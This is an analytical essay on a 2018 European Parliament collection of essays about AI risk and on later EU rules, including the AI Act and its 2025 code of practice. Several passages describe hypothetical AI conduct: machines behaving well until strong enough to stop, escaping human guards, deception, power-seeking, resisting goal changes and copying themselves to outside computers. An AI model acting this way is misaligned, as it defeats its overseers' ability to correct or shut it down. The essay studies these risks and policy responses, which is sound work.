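Häggström starts with matters a politician would already have heard about. He gives a paragraph to AI's economic benefits, then discusses unemployment and autonomous weapons before turning to superintelligence, which he introduces as a more exotic and speculative risk, but perhaps no less real. A reader who stops halfway still learns about two dangers that do not depend on superintelligence.

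He then asks whether AI development will ever reach superintelligence, and whether a superintelligent system might do something dangerous. The risk is real only if both answers are yes, so a reader can estimate it by multiplying two rough probabilities. Someone who gave superintelligence a 50% chance this century, and thought it would then have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, would put the risk at 10%. They could also see which of the two estimates a new argument should change.

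Häggström argues against Bentley on the first question and Pinker on the second. He gives the clock time in the video for their remarks, such as 12:08:45 for Bentley's flat denial, so anyone can check his quotations. But a lawmaker who missed the meeting has to read a good deal about one morning's dispute.

Häggström's two questions do not cover whether people could stop a dangerous system. He addresses this separately, mostly by arguing that human guards could keep a superintelligent system in a box for a short while at best. He also compares humans to chimpanzees, conveying in a single clause what it is like to depend on a cleverer species. But unlike chimpanzees, who did not design humans, people decide how to build AI. Häggström relies on this difference himself, since alignment research would otherwise be pointless.

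By 2021 Häggström had become dissatisfied with part of this framing. He wrote that the concept of AGI had encouraged people to think of existential risk as a problem for the far future. They imagine engineers adding one human ability after another, and assume that nothing terrible can happen until the last one is in place. He thought it better to ask which abilities a machine would need to seize power. An MEP who had read only his 2018 essay could easily have formed the view he was later trying to correct.

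Brundage's essay is easier to summarise because he names his three benefits in the introduction, gives each a heading and combines them in the conclusion. Some of his examples come from politics, such as Iran's nuclear programme and the temptations facing a surveillance officer, but he names no opponents. He gives the risks one paragraph and then assumes them away, although he returns to a few at the end. He warns at least four times that he is not making a forecast, but someone who skims the headings will see three benefits stated without conditions.

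He also gives no probabilities. This is defensible, because he had no reliable way to calculate them, but he and Häggström both cite a survey that included some. Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and what its long-run consequences would be. The median answer was a 20% chance that the consequences would be extremely good and a 5% chance that they would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Neither essay mentions these figures. They are only opinions, but lawmakers would have learned from them that ordinary AI researchers took both possibilities seriously.

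### The $50 trillion figure

Häggström writes that the consultancy McKinsey estimated in a 2013 report that AI and robotics would add $50 trillion in value worldwide over the next ten years. The total actually comes from *McKinsey* (2015), a blog post by Omohundro, who also wrote about AI drives. McKinsey had estimated the yearly economic impact of 12 technologies in 2025. To get a single number for AI and robotics, Omohundro chose five of the 12 and added up their estimates.

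| Technology | Low estimate for 2025 ($ trillion a year) | High estimate for 2025 ($ trillion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of knowledge work | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Internet of things | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Advanced robotics | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 3D printing | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10.0 | 19.9 |

He then assumed that the impact would rise in a straight line from zero in 2015. The ten-year total is the area of a triangle, so the low estimates give

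½ × 10 years × $10 trillion a year = $50 trillion

and the high ones give $99.5 trillion. He used the low figure to allow for his approximations.

Different choices would have changed the answer considerably. Many people would not count 3D printing or the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet) as AI or robotics, and without them the low total falls to $35.5 trillion. If Omohundro had assumed that the impact grew with the square of time, slowly at first and then faster, the total for all five technologies would have been about $33 trillion. He acknowledged that his straight line ignored such a curve, but pointed out that starting from zero made the total too low.

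Chatham House (2018) also cites McKinsey's 2013 work, but gives $10 trillion to $25 trillion a year by 2025 for robotics, AI and data-intensive activities. A politician who saw that range beside Häggström's $50 trillion might think the two sources disagreed greatly, when the range is per year and Häggström's figure is a ten-year total.

Häggström cites Omohundro's post next to the McKinsey report, so a careful reader could find this out. He also suspected that $50 trillion was too low, because machine learning had advanced faster than expected. His argument does not depend on the figure, since superintelligence would be just as dangerous if AI's economic value were half as great.

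### Other omissions

The essays shorten several other sources just as drastically.

| Claim | Source | What the essay says | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will create enormous economic value | McKinsey, as added up by Omohundro | Häggström: $50 trillion in ten years | Omohundro chose the technologies and the growth path, and $50 trillion is the low end of his range |
| Human-level AI may arrive this century | Müller and Bostrom | Häggström: the 100 most cited AI researchers gave a median date of 2050 | Only 29 of the 100 replied |
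| Systems with different final goals would share some instrumental goals | Bostrom | Häggström: five such goals, for an extremely wide range of final goals | Bostrom's exceptions, especially to goal preservation |
| Races lead developers to neglect safety | Armstrong and colleagues | Brundage: a single clause | When teams would stay safe anyway, and how knowledge of rivals can add to the danger |

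Omitting the response rate makes the survey look stronger than it was. Of the 100 researchers, 29 replied, and their median answer was 2050, so only about 15 said that human-level AI was as likely as not by that year. But the omission barely weakens Häggström's conclusion that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

Leaving out Bostrom's qualifications matters more. In the 2012 paper that Häggström cites, Bostrom describes several situations in which an intelligent agent would have good reason to change its final goals. The agent might care what its own goals are, as a person may want to become less selfish. Part of a goal might take up so much memory, and matter so rarely, that the agent would do better to delete it. Or the agent might need others to trust it.

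Trust is the most interesting exception for real AI systems, because they have to deal with people and with one another. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could make 100 tonnes of paperclips alone, or 150 tonnes with partners who will help only if it truly values keeping its promises. It would make more paperclips by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal. Häggström later wrote a paper with the economist James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy on how the theory must change when an AI interacts with other agents. In his 2018 essay, he gave lawmakers the rule without these exceptions, though he told them the theory might need revising.

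Bostrom also warned that an agent might pursue the convergent goals in ways that would never occur to people. A list of five goals can suggest that we know what to look for. The last item on Häggström's list, keeping a low profile, comes from Bostrom's separate discussion of machines that behave well until they are strong enough to stop doing so. It isn't on Bostrom's list of convergent goals.

Brundage's clause about races is accurate, but it would not help anyone design a policy. A lawmaker who knows only that races are dangerous might make companies publish how capable their systems are, which usually increases the risk in the model. The model's other factors, such as how many teams are competing and how much each minds losing, would have been more useful to her.

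### The foreword

In her foreword, Giménez Barbat picks out the ideas she considers most useful to politicians. In the Spanish edition of Bentley and colleagues, she warns politicians against legislating on problems that do not exist. The contributors, however, disagree about which problems exist.

In the foreword, she blames an ancestral tendency to pessimism for exaggerated fears, such as the idea that a superintelligence will inevitably turn against humanity. Like Bentley, she then treats the danger as a myth and pure science fiction. Häggström writes that a catastrophe is plausible enough to make it worth working out how to prevent it, but he does not call it inevitable. The foreword omits this.

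The foreword cites Häggström's essay only for the McKinsey figure on how much money AI will make, although most of the essay is about how AI might kill everyone. The Spanish foreword gives that figure as 30,000 million dollars ($30 billion), but the Spanish text of the essay gives $50 trillion, more than 1,600 times as much.

The Spanish word *billón* means a million million, which is a trillion in English, so a mistranslation could explain a thousandfold difference, but not the change from 50 to 30.

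She gives Brundage more space. She reports that AI has countless possible malicious uses, and that people can be very optimistic if the conditions in his essay are met. But she introduces this as the idea that AI will create a prosperous society, and says it will help solve complex problems and take over certain decisions, which will avoid prejudice and abuse. Brundage wrote only that AI could remove some human bias, and he listed biased algorithms among the harms to prevent. By changing "could" to "will", she made his essay sound like a forecast, though he had repeatedly said it was not one.

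An MEP who read only the foreword would have been told that one contributor had exposed superintelligence as a myth, but not that another had answered him. No foreword of this length could do justice to four essays, though, and Giménez Barbat did publish Häggström's and Metzinger's in full. Boucher's introduction, which comes next, is more neutral. He writes that people can make a rational case for optimism or pessimism about humanity's future, depending on what they measure.

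### "May be small"

The Parliament had already condensed the arguments eleven days after the meeting, when Boucher and Lawrie summarised each panellist in a few lines. They wrote that Häggström thought the chances of significant negative impacts "may be small and little understood", but that the impacts were grave enough to demand attention. In his essay, he calls it quite plausible that AI will eventually reach superintelligence, and he thinks humanity would probably be doomed if such a machine's final goal were to maximise paperclips.

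The summary describes his talk, and he may have spoken more cautiously in Brussels. But he based the essay on his preparation for the meeting, and the two versions give a lawmaker different arguments for acting. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected loss among 7.5 billion people would be 7,500 lives. The case for action would depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and many people distrust such reasoning because anyone can invent a less likely disaster with more victims. At 5% or 10%, the case doesn't need that reasoning, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

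In the same summary, Boucher and Lawrie leave out almost all of Brundage's argument. They report him as saying that AI could have large and varied effects and that people should shape it to get the benefits and limit the problems, which nearly everyone in the room could have agreed with. They also leave out Pinker's dismissal of AI risk and report only his lecture on human progress.

In his April 2018 announcement of the collection, Boucher mentioned "extreme predictions" of a society without jobs and an earth without humans. These resemble Brundage's leisure society and Häggström's catastrophe, although neither man predicted that his scenario would happen. Boucher added that experts can usually imagine a range of outcomes, which fairly describes both essays.

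A year later, Boucher's briefing for the Parliament, *Why artificial intelligence matters* (2019), contrasted AI tools for diagnosing cancer early with self-replicating robots that might have extreme effects centuries from now. Boucher called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future", though he thought all kinds of AI deserved discussion. Häggström's argument had not relied on self-replicating robots, and he had warned readers not to treat an uncertain date as a distant one. Dividing AI into present tools and remote speculation makes that warning easy to forget.

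### Häggström's review and Pinker's recommendation

On 30 March 2018, four days after the date on the collection, Häggström reviewed it on his blog. He praised Brundage's and Metzinger's essays, declined out of modesty to rate his own, and called Bentley's "abysmally bad". The review was hardly impartial, since he spent most of it attacking Bentley, a fellow contributor he had disliked in Brussels.

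Some of Häggström's complaints are still good. Bentley presents himself as speaking for the people who understand AI best, but prominent AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan take the danger seriously. Häggström adds that nobody expects farmers to be especially good at predicting the future of agriculture. The comparison is a little unfair, because a farmer may know about practical obstacles that a forecaster overlooks, but that knowledge would not justify certainty about the next century. Bentley also writes that even world experts are terrible at predicting the future, and he gives no reason why his own prediction should be an exception.

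Häggström's summary of Brundage is friendly but changes the argument. According to Häggström, Brundage thinks that if an AI breakthrough has good consequences, there is a chance that the outcome will be very, very good. That version is nearly a tautology. Brundage's own condition was that people solve certain problems, so he still had to show that AI would then do much good.

Pinker took the opposite view of Bentley's essay. His endorsement, which the Parliament printed, had praised the whole collection. Häggström reports that a few days after publication, Pinker tweeted that he "especially" recommended Bentley's contribution, adding that he made similar arguments in *Enlightenment Now*. Häggström wondered whether there was a name for the fallacy of accepting any argument whose conclusion one likes, though he does not show that this was Pinker's reason. Both the tweet and the foreword directed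 readers first to Bentley, the contributor most certain that there was nothing to fear.

The paperclip story also caused trouble. In January 2019, ten months after Häggström had called it a caricature in print, Pinker still answered it literally. He wrote that a machine designed only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, and that this was "exactly why no one would ever implement" one. Readers remember a vivid example, but they tend to argue with it instead of the general point. A program told to maximise a bank's profits would have been duller but harder to dismiss, because people do build such programs.

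Häggström complained that Pinker imagines researchers on existential risk announcing that humanity is doomed, when nearly all of them say there are risks that people need to find ways to avoid. Giménez Barbat's use of the word "inevitably" shows the same misunderstanding.

### Reception beyond the contributors

Brundage discussed his reception in Brussels with Danaher on Philosophical Disquisitions in January 2018. The show notes list it as the last topic of the interview and do not summarise his answer. According to the notes, Danaher also asked whether people would use AI for malicious purposes and whether safe AI was possible without global coordination. These are among the problems that Brundage had assumed away. Danaher asked about them although he had commented on earlier versions of Brundage's ideas and knew why Brundage had made the assumption.

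There are few public mentions of the collection outside this small circle. PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted part of Boucher's introduction. On 17 April 2018, Information for Practice, a New York University site that lists new research, posted the European Parliament's short description of the collection. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) still listed the collection among the Parliament's AI publications, alongside newer work on disinformation and algorithmic decisions.

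Such notices show that people could find the essays, but not that anyone used them. There is little sign that newspapers or MEPs cited either essay. MEPs may still have read them or heard the arguments from colleagues.

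## What the essays asked of legislators, and what EU law later did

In their essays in Bentley and colleagues, Häggström and Brundage propose no law, budget or institution for MEPs to vote on. Both make requests, but they seldom say who should carry them out.

### What Häggström and Brundage wanted

Häggström wants people to assess the risks of inequality, an AI arms race and misaligned superintelligence, and to work out how to reduce them. He wants alignment research to start now and an open debate about the risk of catastrophe. He also asks whose values a superintelligent machine should have, and whether that should be decided democratically or in some other way. He doesn't suggest that the European Parliament take up this question, although parliaments spend much of their time settling disagreements about values.

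Häggström came closest to a legislative demand when he quoted the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, but his extract ends before the demand, with the signatories' view that a military AI arms race would not benefit humanity. They then compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and in the last sentence they called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The institute, which published the letter, counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in AI and robotics. Häggström had signed the letter, so he presumably supported the ban, but an MEP would have had to look up the reference to find the demand.

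Brundage asks for even less and leaves readers to work out which policies would meet his conditions. The table lists some obvious candidates, none of which he proposes.

| Brundage's condition | What a legislature could do |
|---|---|
| People can control AI systems | Pay for alignment research, or make safety tests compulsory |
| Nobody uses AI maliciously | Restrict access to dangerous models |
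| AI does no unintended harm, such as discrimination | Require audits of programs used in hiring or policing |
| No group gains undue power or wealth | Strengthen competition law, or tax the profits of automation |
| Developers do not race | Set common safety rules and negotiate with other countries |

These policies differ greatly in cost and in who would oppose them. Someone who accepts all five conditions could support generous research grants and no regulation, or strict regulation and no grants, and the essay gives no basis for choosing between them. Brundage mentions a minimum income, a ban on automating certain jobs and audits of surveillance software, but only as things a future society might try.

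### Metzinger's fifteen recommendations

Metzinger (2018) makes the most specific requests in the collection. His *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* contains fifteen numbered recommendations, most of them addressed to the EU by name.

| Problem | Numbers | What he asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Companies may move research to countries with weak safety rules | 1–3 | A European AI charter at once, work towards a global one, and money for international cooperation |
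| An AI arms race | 4–6 | A ban on research into offensive autonomous weapons in the EU, research on how much autonomy is acceptable in defensive systems, and a major diplomatic initiative |
| Conscious machines that might suffer | 7–9 | A ban on research that aims at or risks creating them, and research on machine consciousness and its ethics |
| Unemployment and social division | 10–12 | Fair sharing of productivity gains, and research on basic income and retraining |
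| Research ethics | 13–14 | A code of conduct for researchers, and training for ethicists who specialise in AI |
| Governments that react too slowly | 15 | Research into faster ways of making and enforcing rules |

Metzinger asked for research, training or other spending in eight of his fifteen recommendations, but never named a sum. He asked for bans in only two. He considered a worldwide agreement on safety standards highly unlikely, given the incentives, and thought it might already be too late to prevent an arms race.

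He argues for the weapons ban on the grounds that autonomous weapons react faster and faster, which gives each side a reason to let its machines decide more. If one army's system fires within a second and the other's waits half a minute for an officer's approval, the second army will be tempted to drop the approval step. Both could give up almost all human control, even though neither wanted to.

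To address the slowness of governments, he suggests a coordination committee for AI, an idea from the legal scholar Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach. The committee would collect information, give early warning of problems and connect the many bodies already working on them. It would have influence only if everyone concerned trusted it as an honest broker.

None of the fifteen recommendations deals directly with superintelligence. Metzinger says that self-improving systems that nobody has reliably aligned might be a reason to give up a line of research, but he leaves open what would justify doing so. As a precedent, he cites a group of influenza researchers who voluntarily paused experiments that could make viruses spread more easily. The collection therefore gave MEPs no specific proposal about the risk that takes up most of Häggström's essay.

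In a debate that Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy summarises, Metzinger contrasted the uncertain possibility of superhuman intelligence by 2070 with a more likely surge in unemployment around 2030. He thought governments should deal with both, but in different ways. He repeated his fifteen recommendations in *Whither Artificial Intelligence?*, a collection edited by Wolff (2018) after a public debate in Brussels that July.

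### Bentley's certificates

Bentley warns that extravagant claims about AI attract investment and then regulation, which stifles innovation when the technology disappoints. He still wants safety rules and a certificate for each safety-critical use of AI, and asks why driverless cars have no road tests. He also wants new driving tests for their owners, approved signals to show pedestrians that a car has detected them, and rules to stop personalised news from polarising people.

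Bentley argues that a system that keeps learning should have to retake its tests, as human pilots do. He also wants people who work with AI to be trained and certified, because a driver who has not practised taking over is dangerous when a self-driving car reaches the limit of its abilities.

Legislators could use these suggestions more easily than anything in Häggström's or Brundage's essay, because a regulator can write down what a car must do at a pedestrian crossing. But the suggestions suit machines with one job. A language model that gives medical advice and writes software would need a different test for each use, including uses its makers never thought of. Bentley didn't expect anyone to build such a general system, so he had no reason to plan for one.

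### The "Malicious Use" report

In February 2018, a month before the collection came out, Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which his essay cites. They recommend that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent misuse. They also recommend that researchers consider how others might misuse their work, let this influence what they study, and warn the people affected when they foresee harm. Their remaining recommendations are to borrow methods from fields with more experience of such problems, especially computer security, and to bring a wider range of people into the discussion.

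The report lists measures for further study. Developers could hire people to attack their systems and look for weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. They could assess the dangers of a discovery before publishing it, or keep a powerful model on their own computers and let customers use it only through a controlled service. Governments could monitor resources that AI depends on, such as specialised hardware.

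Even here, Brundage and his co-authors did not draft a law. Most of the attacks they described had not happened yet, and developers could adopt many of their ideas without legislation. Brundage was working at OpenAI by February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and released it in stages, though no legislature had asked it to.

### Whether general requests suited lawmakers

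There are good reasons to write to MEPs in general terms. The Parliament can amend and vote on EU laws, but normally only the Commission can propose them, so a detailed bill would have gone to the wrong institution. Technical details would also have dated quickly, since nobody in 2018 could have written sensible rules for the language models of 2026. But an MEP who understood why a capable system might resist correction could apply that understanding to whatever the Commission later proposed.

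The essays also fit what STOA wanted. In his introduction, carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, Boucher asked for spaces to observe, reflect and debate until people knew more about AI's effects, and for responses "where necessary". Two years later, STOA offered a wide range of policy options (regulatory, technological and social) in Boucher's *Artificial intelligence* (2020).

Many MEPs no longer needed a general introduction to the subject. In its February 2017 resolution on robotics, the Parliament had already accepted that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, and asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. Members who had voted for it could reasonably have wanted to know what to do next.

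Häggström also missed a good opportunity to ask for alignment research funding. In June 2018 the Commission proposed Horizon Europe, the EU's next research programme, and MEPs had a say in its budget. The programme eventually received about €95.5 billion for seven years. One thousandth of that would have given alignment research more than €13 million a year, at a time when very few people worked on it. His argument for starting early would have supported such a request.

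The omission matters less in Brundage's essay, because he set out to describe what people could gain from AI. Häggström told his readers there might be no time to lose, so they needed to know what to do.

### Weapons and the 2019 ethics guidelines

The Parliament's first action was on weapons. In September 2018 it passed a resolution urging EU governments to work for an international ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The resolution cites the 2015 open letter, but not Häggström's essay.

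The 2021 law that set up the European Defence Fund bars EU funding for lethal weapons of this kind, with an exception for defensive countermeasures. This is the closest EU law has come to Metzinger's fourth recommendation, but national governments can still fund such weapons.

The Commission announced its plans for civilian AI in April 2018, a month after the collection was published. According to Wolff, the plans consisted of at least €20 billion of public and private investment by the end of 2020, preparation for changes in the labour market, and an ethical and legal framework that included guidelines on AI ethics. The Commission appointed 52 experts, including Metzinger, to write the guidelines.

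Their draft of December 2018 contained a short passage on longer-term concerns, including conscious machines and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The experts noted that they disagreed strongly about this passage. In the final version of April 2019, they kept only a general remark about such concerns and wrote in a footnote that many people consider these possibilities unrealistic. The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability.

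Metzinger attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as soon as they appeared, complaining that they left out long-term risks and were deliberately vague. He had helped draw up a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that industry representatives had insisted on dropping the term, and that the guidelines now contained only the phrase "critical concerns".

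This account comes from a man who lost the argument, and a group of 52 people will often drop ideas that many of its members find speculative. But on long-term risks, the two published versions support his account. The change made little practical difference at first because the guidelines were voluntary, but it suggests that Häggström's worry still had few defenders in Brussels.

### The AI Act

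The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, came into force in August 2024. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. The Act bans some uses, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. These bans partly address Metzinger's red lines and his fears about machines that steer people's choices. The Act classes other systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, as high-risk, and their makers must assess them against a list of requirements before selling them.

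This part of the Act resembles Bentley's certificates because it requires a new assessment after a major change to a high-risk system, even if the system has passed before. The Act is less strict than Bentley's system in two ways. It lets the makers of most high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, and it does not require a new one for a system that keeps learning if its maker described the expected changes at the start. Driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle law, to which the EU added approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022.

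The proposal had no separate duties for models with many uses. National governments and the Parliament added them during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT made the subject urgent. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning serious harm could spread widely because the model is so capable. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

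A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations is

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore crosses the line after about 17 trillion tokens. A fixed line gets out of date as methods improve. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years they could match that model with about 1.25 × 10^24 calculations, far below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and can also place a less heavily trained model in the class.

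Companies that provide such models must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble, adopted seven years after Metzinger and Häggström spoke in Brussels, lists risks that include problems of control and alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

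### The code of practice and loss of control

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to show companies how they could comply. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk, has four compulsory subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It names possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. These closely match the instrumental goals on Häggström's list. A company that signs the code must look for such tendencies, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and not go ahead if it isn't. It must also guard against a model trying to copy itself to computers outside the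 company.

However, each company sets its own standard for what is acceptable, so if two companies found the same tendency to deceive in their models, one could release its model and the other hold back. Signing the code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but can choose how to show that it does.

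The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Companies that follow the code are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but this helps most with models they intend to sell. A law about products could apply too late to a machine like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which becomes superintelligent while its owners are using it in their own factory.

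Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a company to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If skipping a safety test would earn it an extra €1 billion, even the certainty of that fine would not deter it, so the power to have the model withdrawn matters more.

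As of October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers. This is unsurprising, since the powers are only two months old and the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it. The attack on Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the powers began, during testing, the stage the Act covers least well.

The Commission could not enforce these rules until more than eight years after the collection was published. This delay supports Metzinger's complaint that governments respond too slowly to AI, although the EU still acted before most of the world.

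### Whether the essays influenced the rules

No published document appears to trace the guidelines, the Act or the code to Häggström's essay or Brundage's. Common sources better explain the similarity between Häggström's list and the code. Omohundro and Bostrom had described the goals on that list years before the meeting in Brussels, and by 2023 prominent AI researchers were warning about them in public. One of those researchers, Yoshua Bengio, chaired a working group that helped write the code. ChatGPT probably did more than any essay to persuade legislators that general-purpose AI needed rules.

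The later history of Metzinger's contribution is easier to trace, at least in academic writing. He expanded it into a chapter for Cambridge University Press, and according to a note there, the text originated in his lecture at the Parliament on 19 October 2017.

MEPs continue to hear Häggström's argument from others. Stuart Russell told MEPs at a meeting in Brussels, "We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control." He said history might record this as the biggest moral failure of government ever. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, reported his remarks in its article *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

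### What the authors ask of governments now

In 2021 Metzinger renewed his most unusual request, calling for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at or knowingly risks creating conscious machines. The EU has not adopted a moratorium on such research.

Brundage's requests have become more concrete. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that neither the company nor the world was ready for AGI, and urged the US Congress to fund the government's AI Safety Institute properly. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of the leading AI companies but does not conduct them.

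An audit, as Brundage uses the term, would examine a company's internal records, its security and how it makes decisions about safety, as well as testing its finished models. He and his co-authors describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is close to present practice, in which outsiders do some testing with limited access. The highest would be reliable enough for rival countries to base a treaty on it. This work develops the case he made for monitored agreements in his 2018 essay.

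Audits are less reliable when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad investments whose sellers paid them. Governments could reduce this problem by licensing or choosing auditors. The EU's code already calls for companies to use independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, but allows exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified one.

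Häggström now supports much stronger action than he requested in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. The signatories also wanted measures that an MEP could have voted for: specialised regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

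Häggström still introduces the subject gradually. He began his 2025 lecture in Lund "at a more down-to-earth end", as he put it in Swedish, with the question of whether AI can diagnose illness better than doctors.
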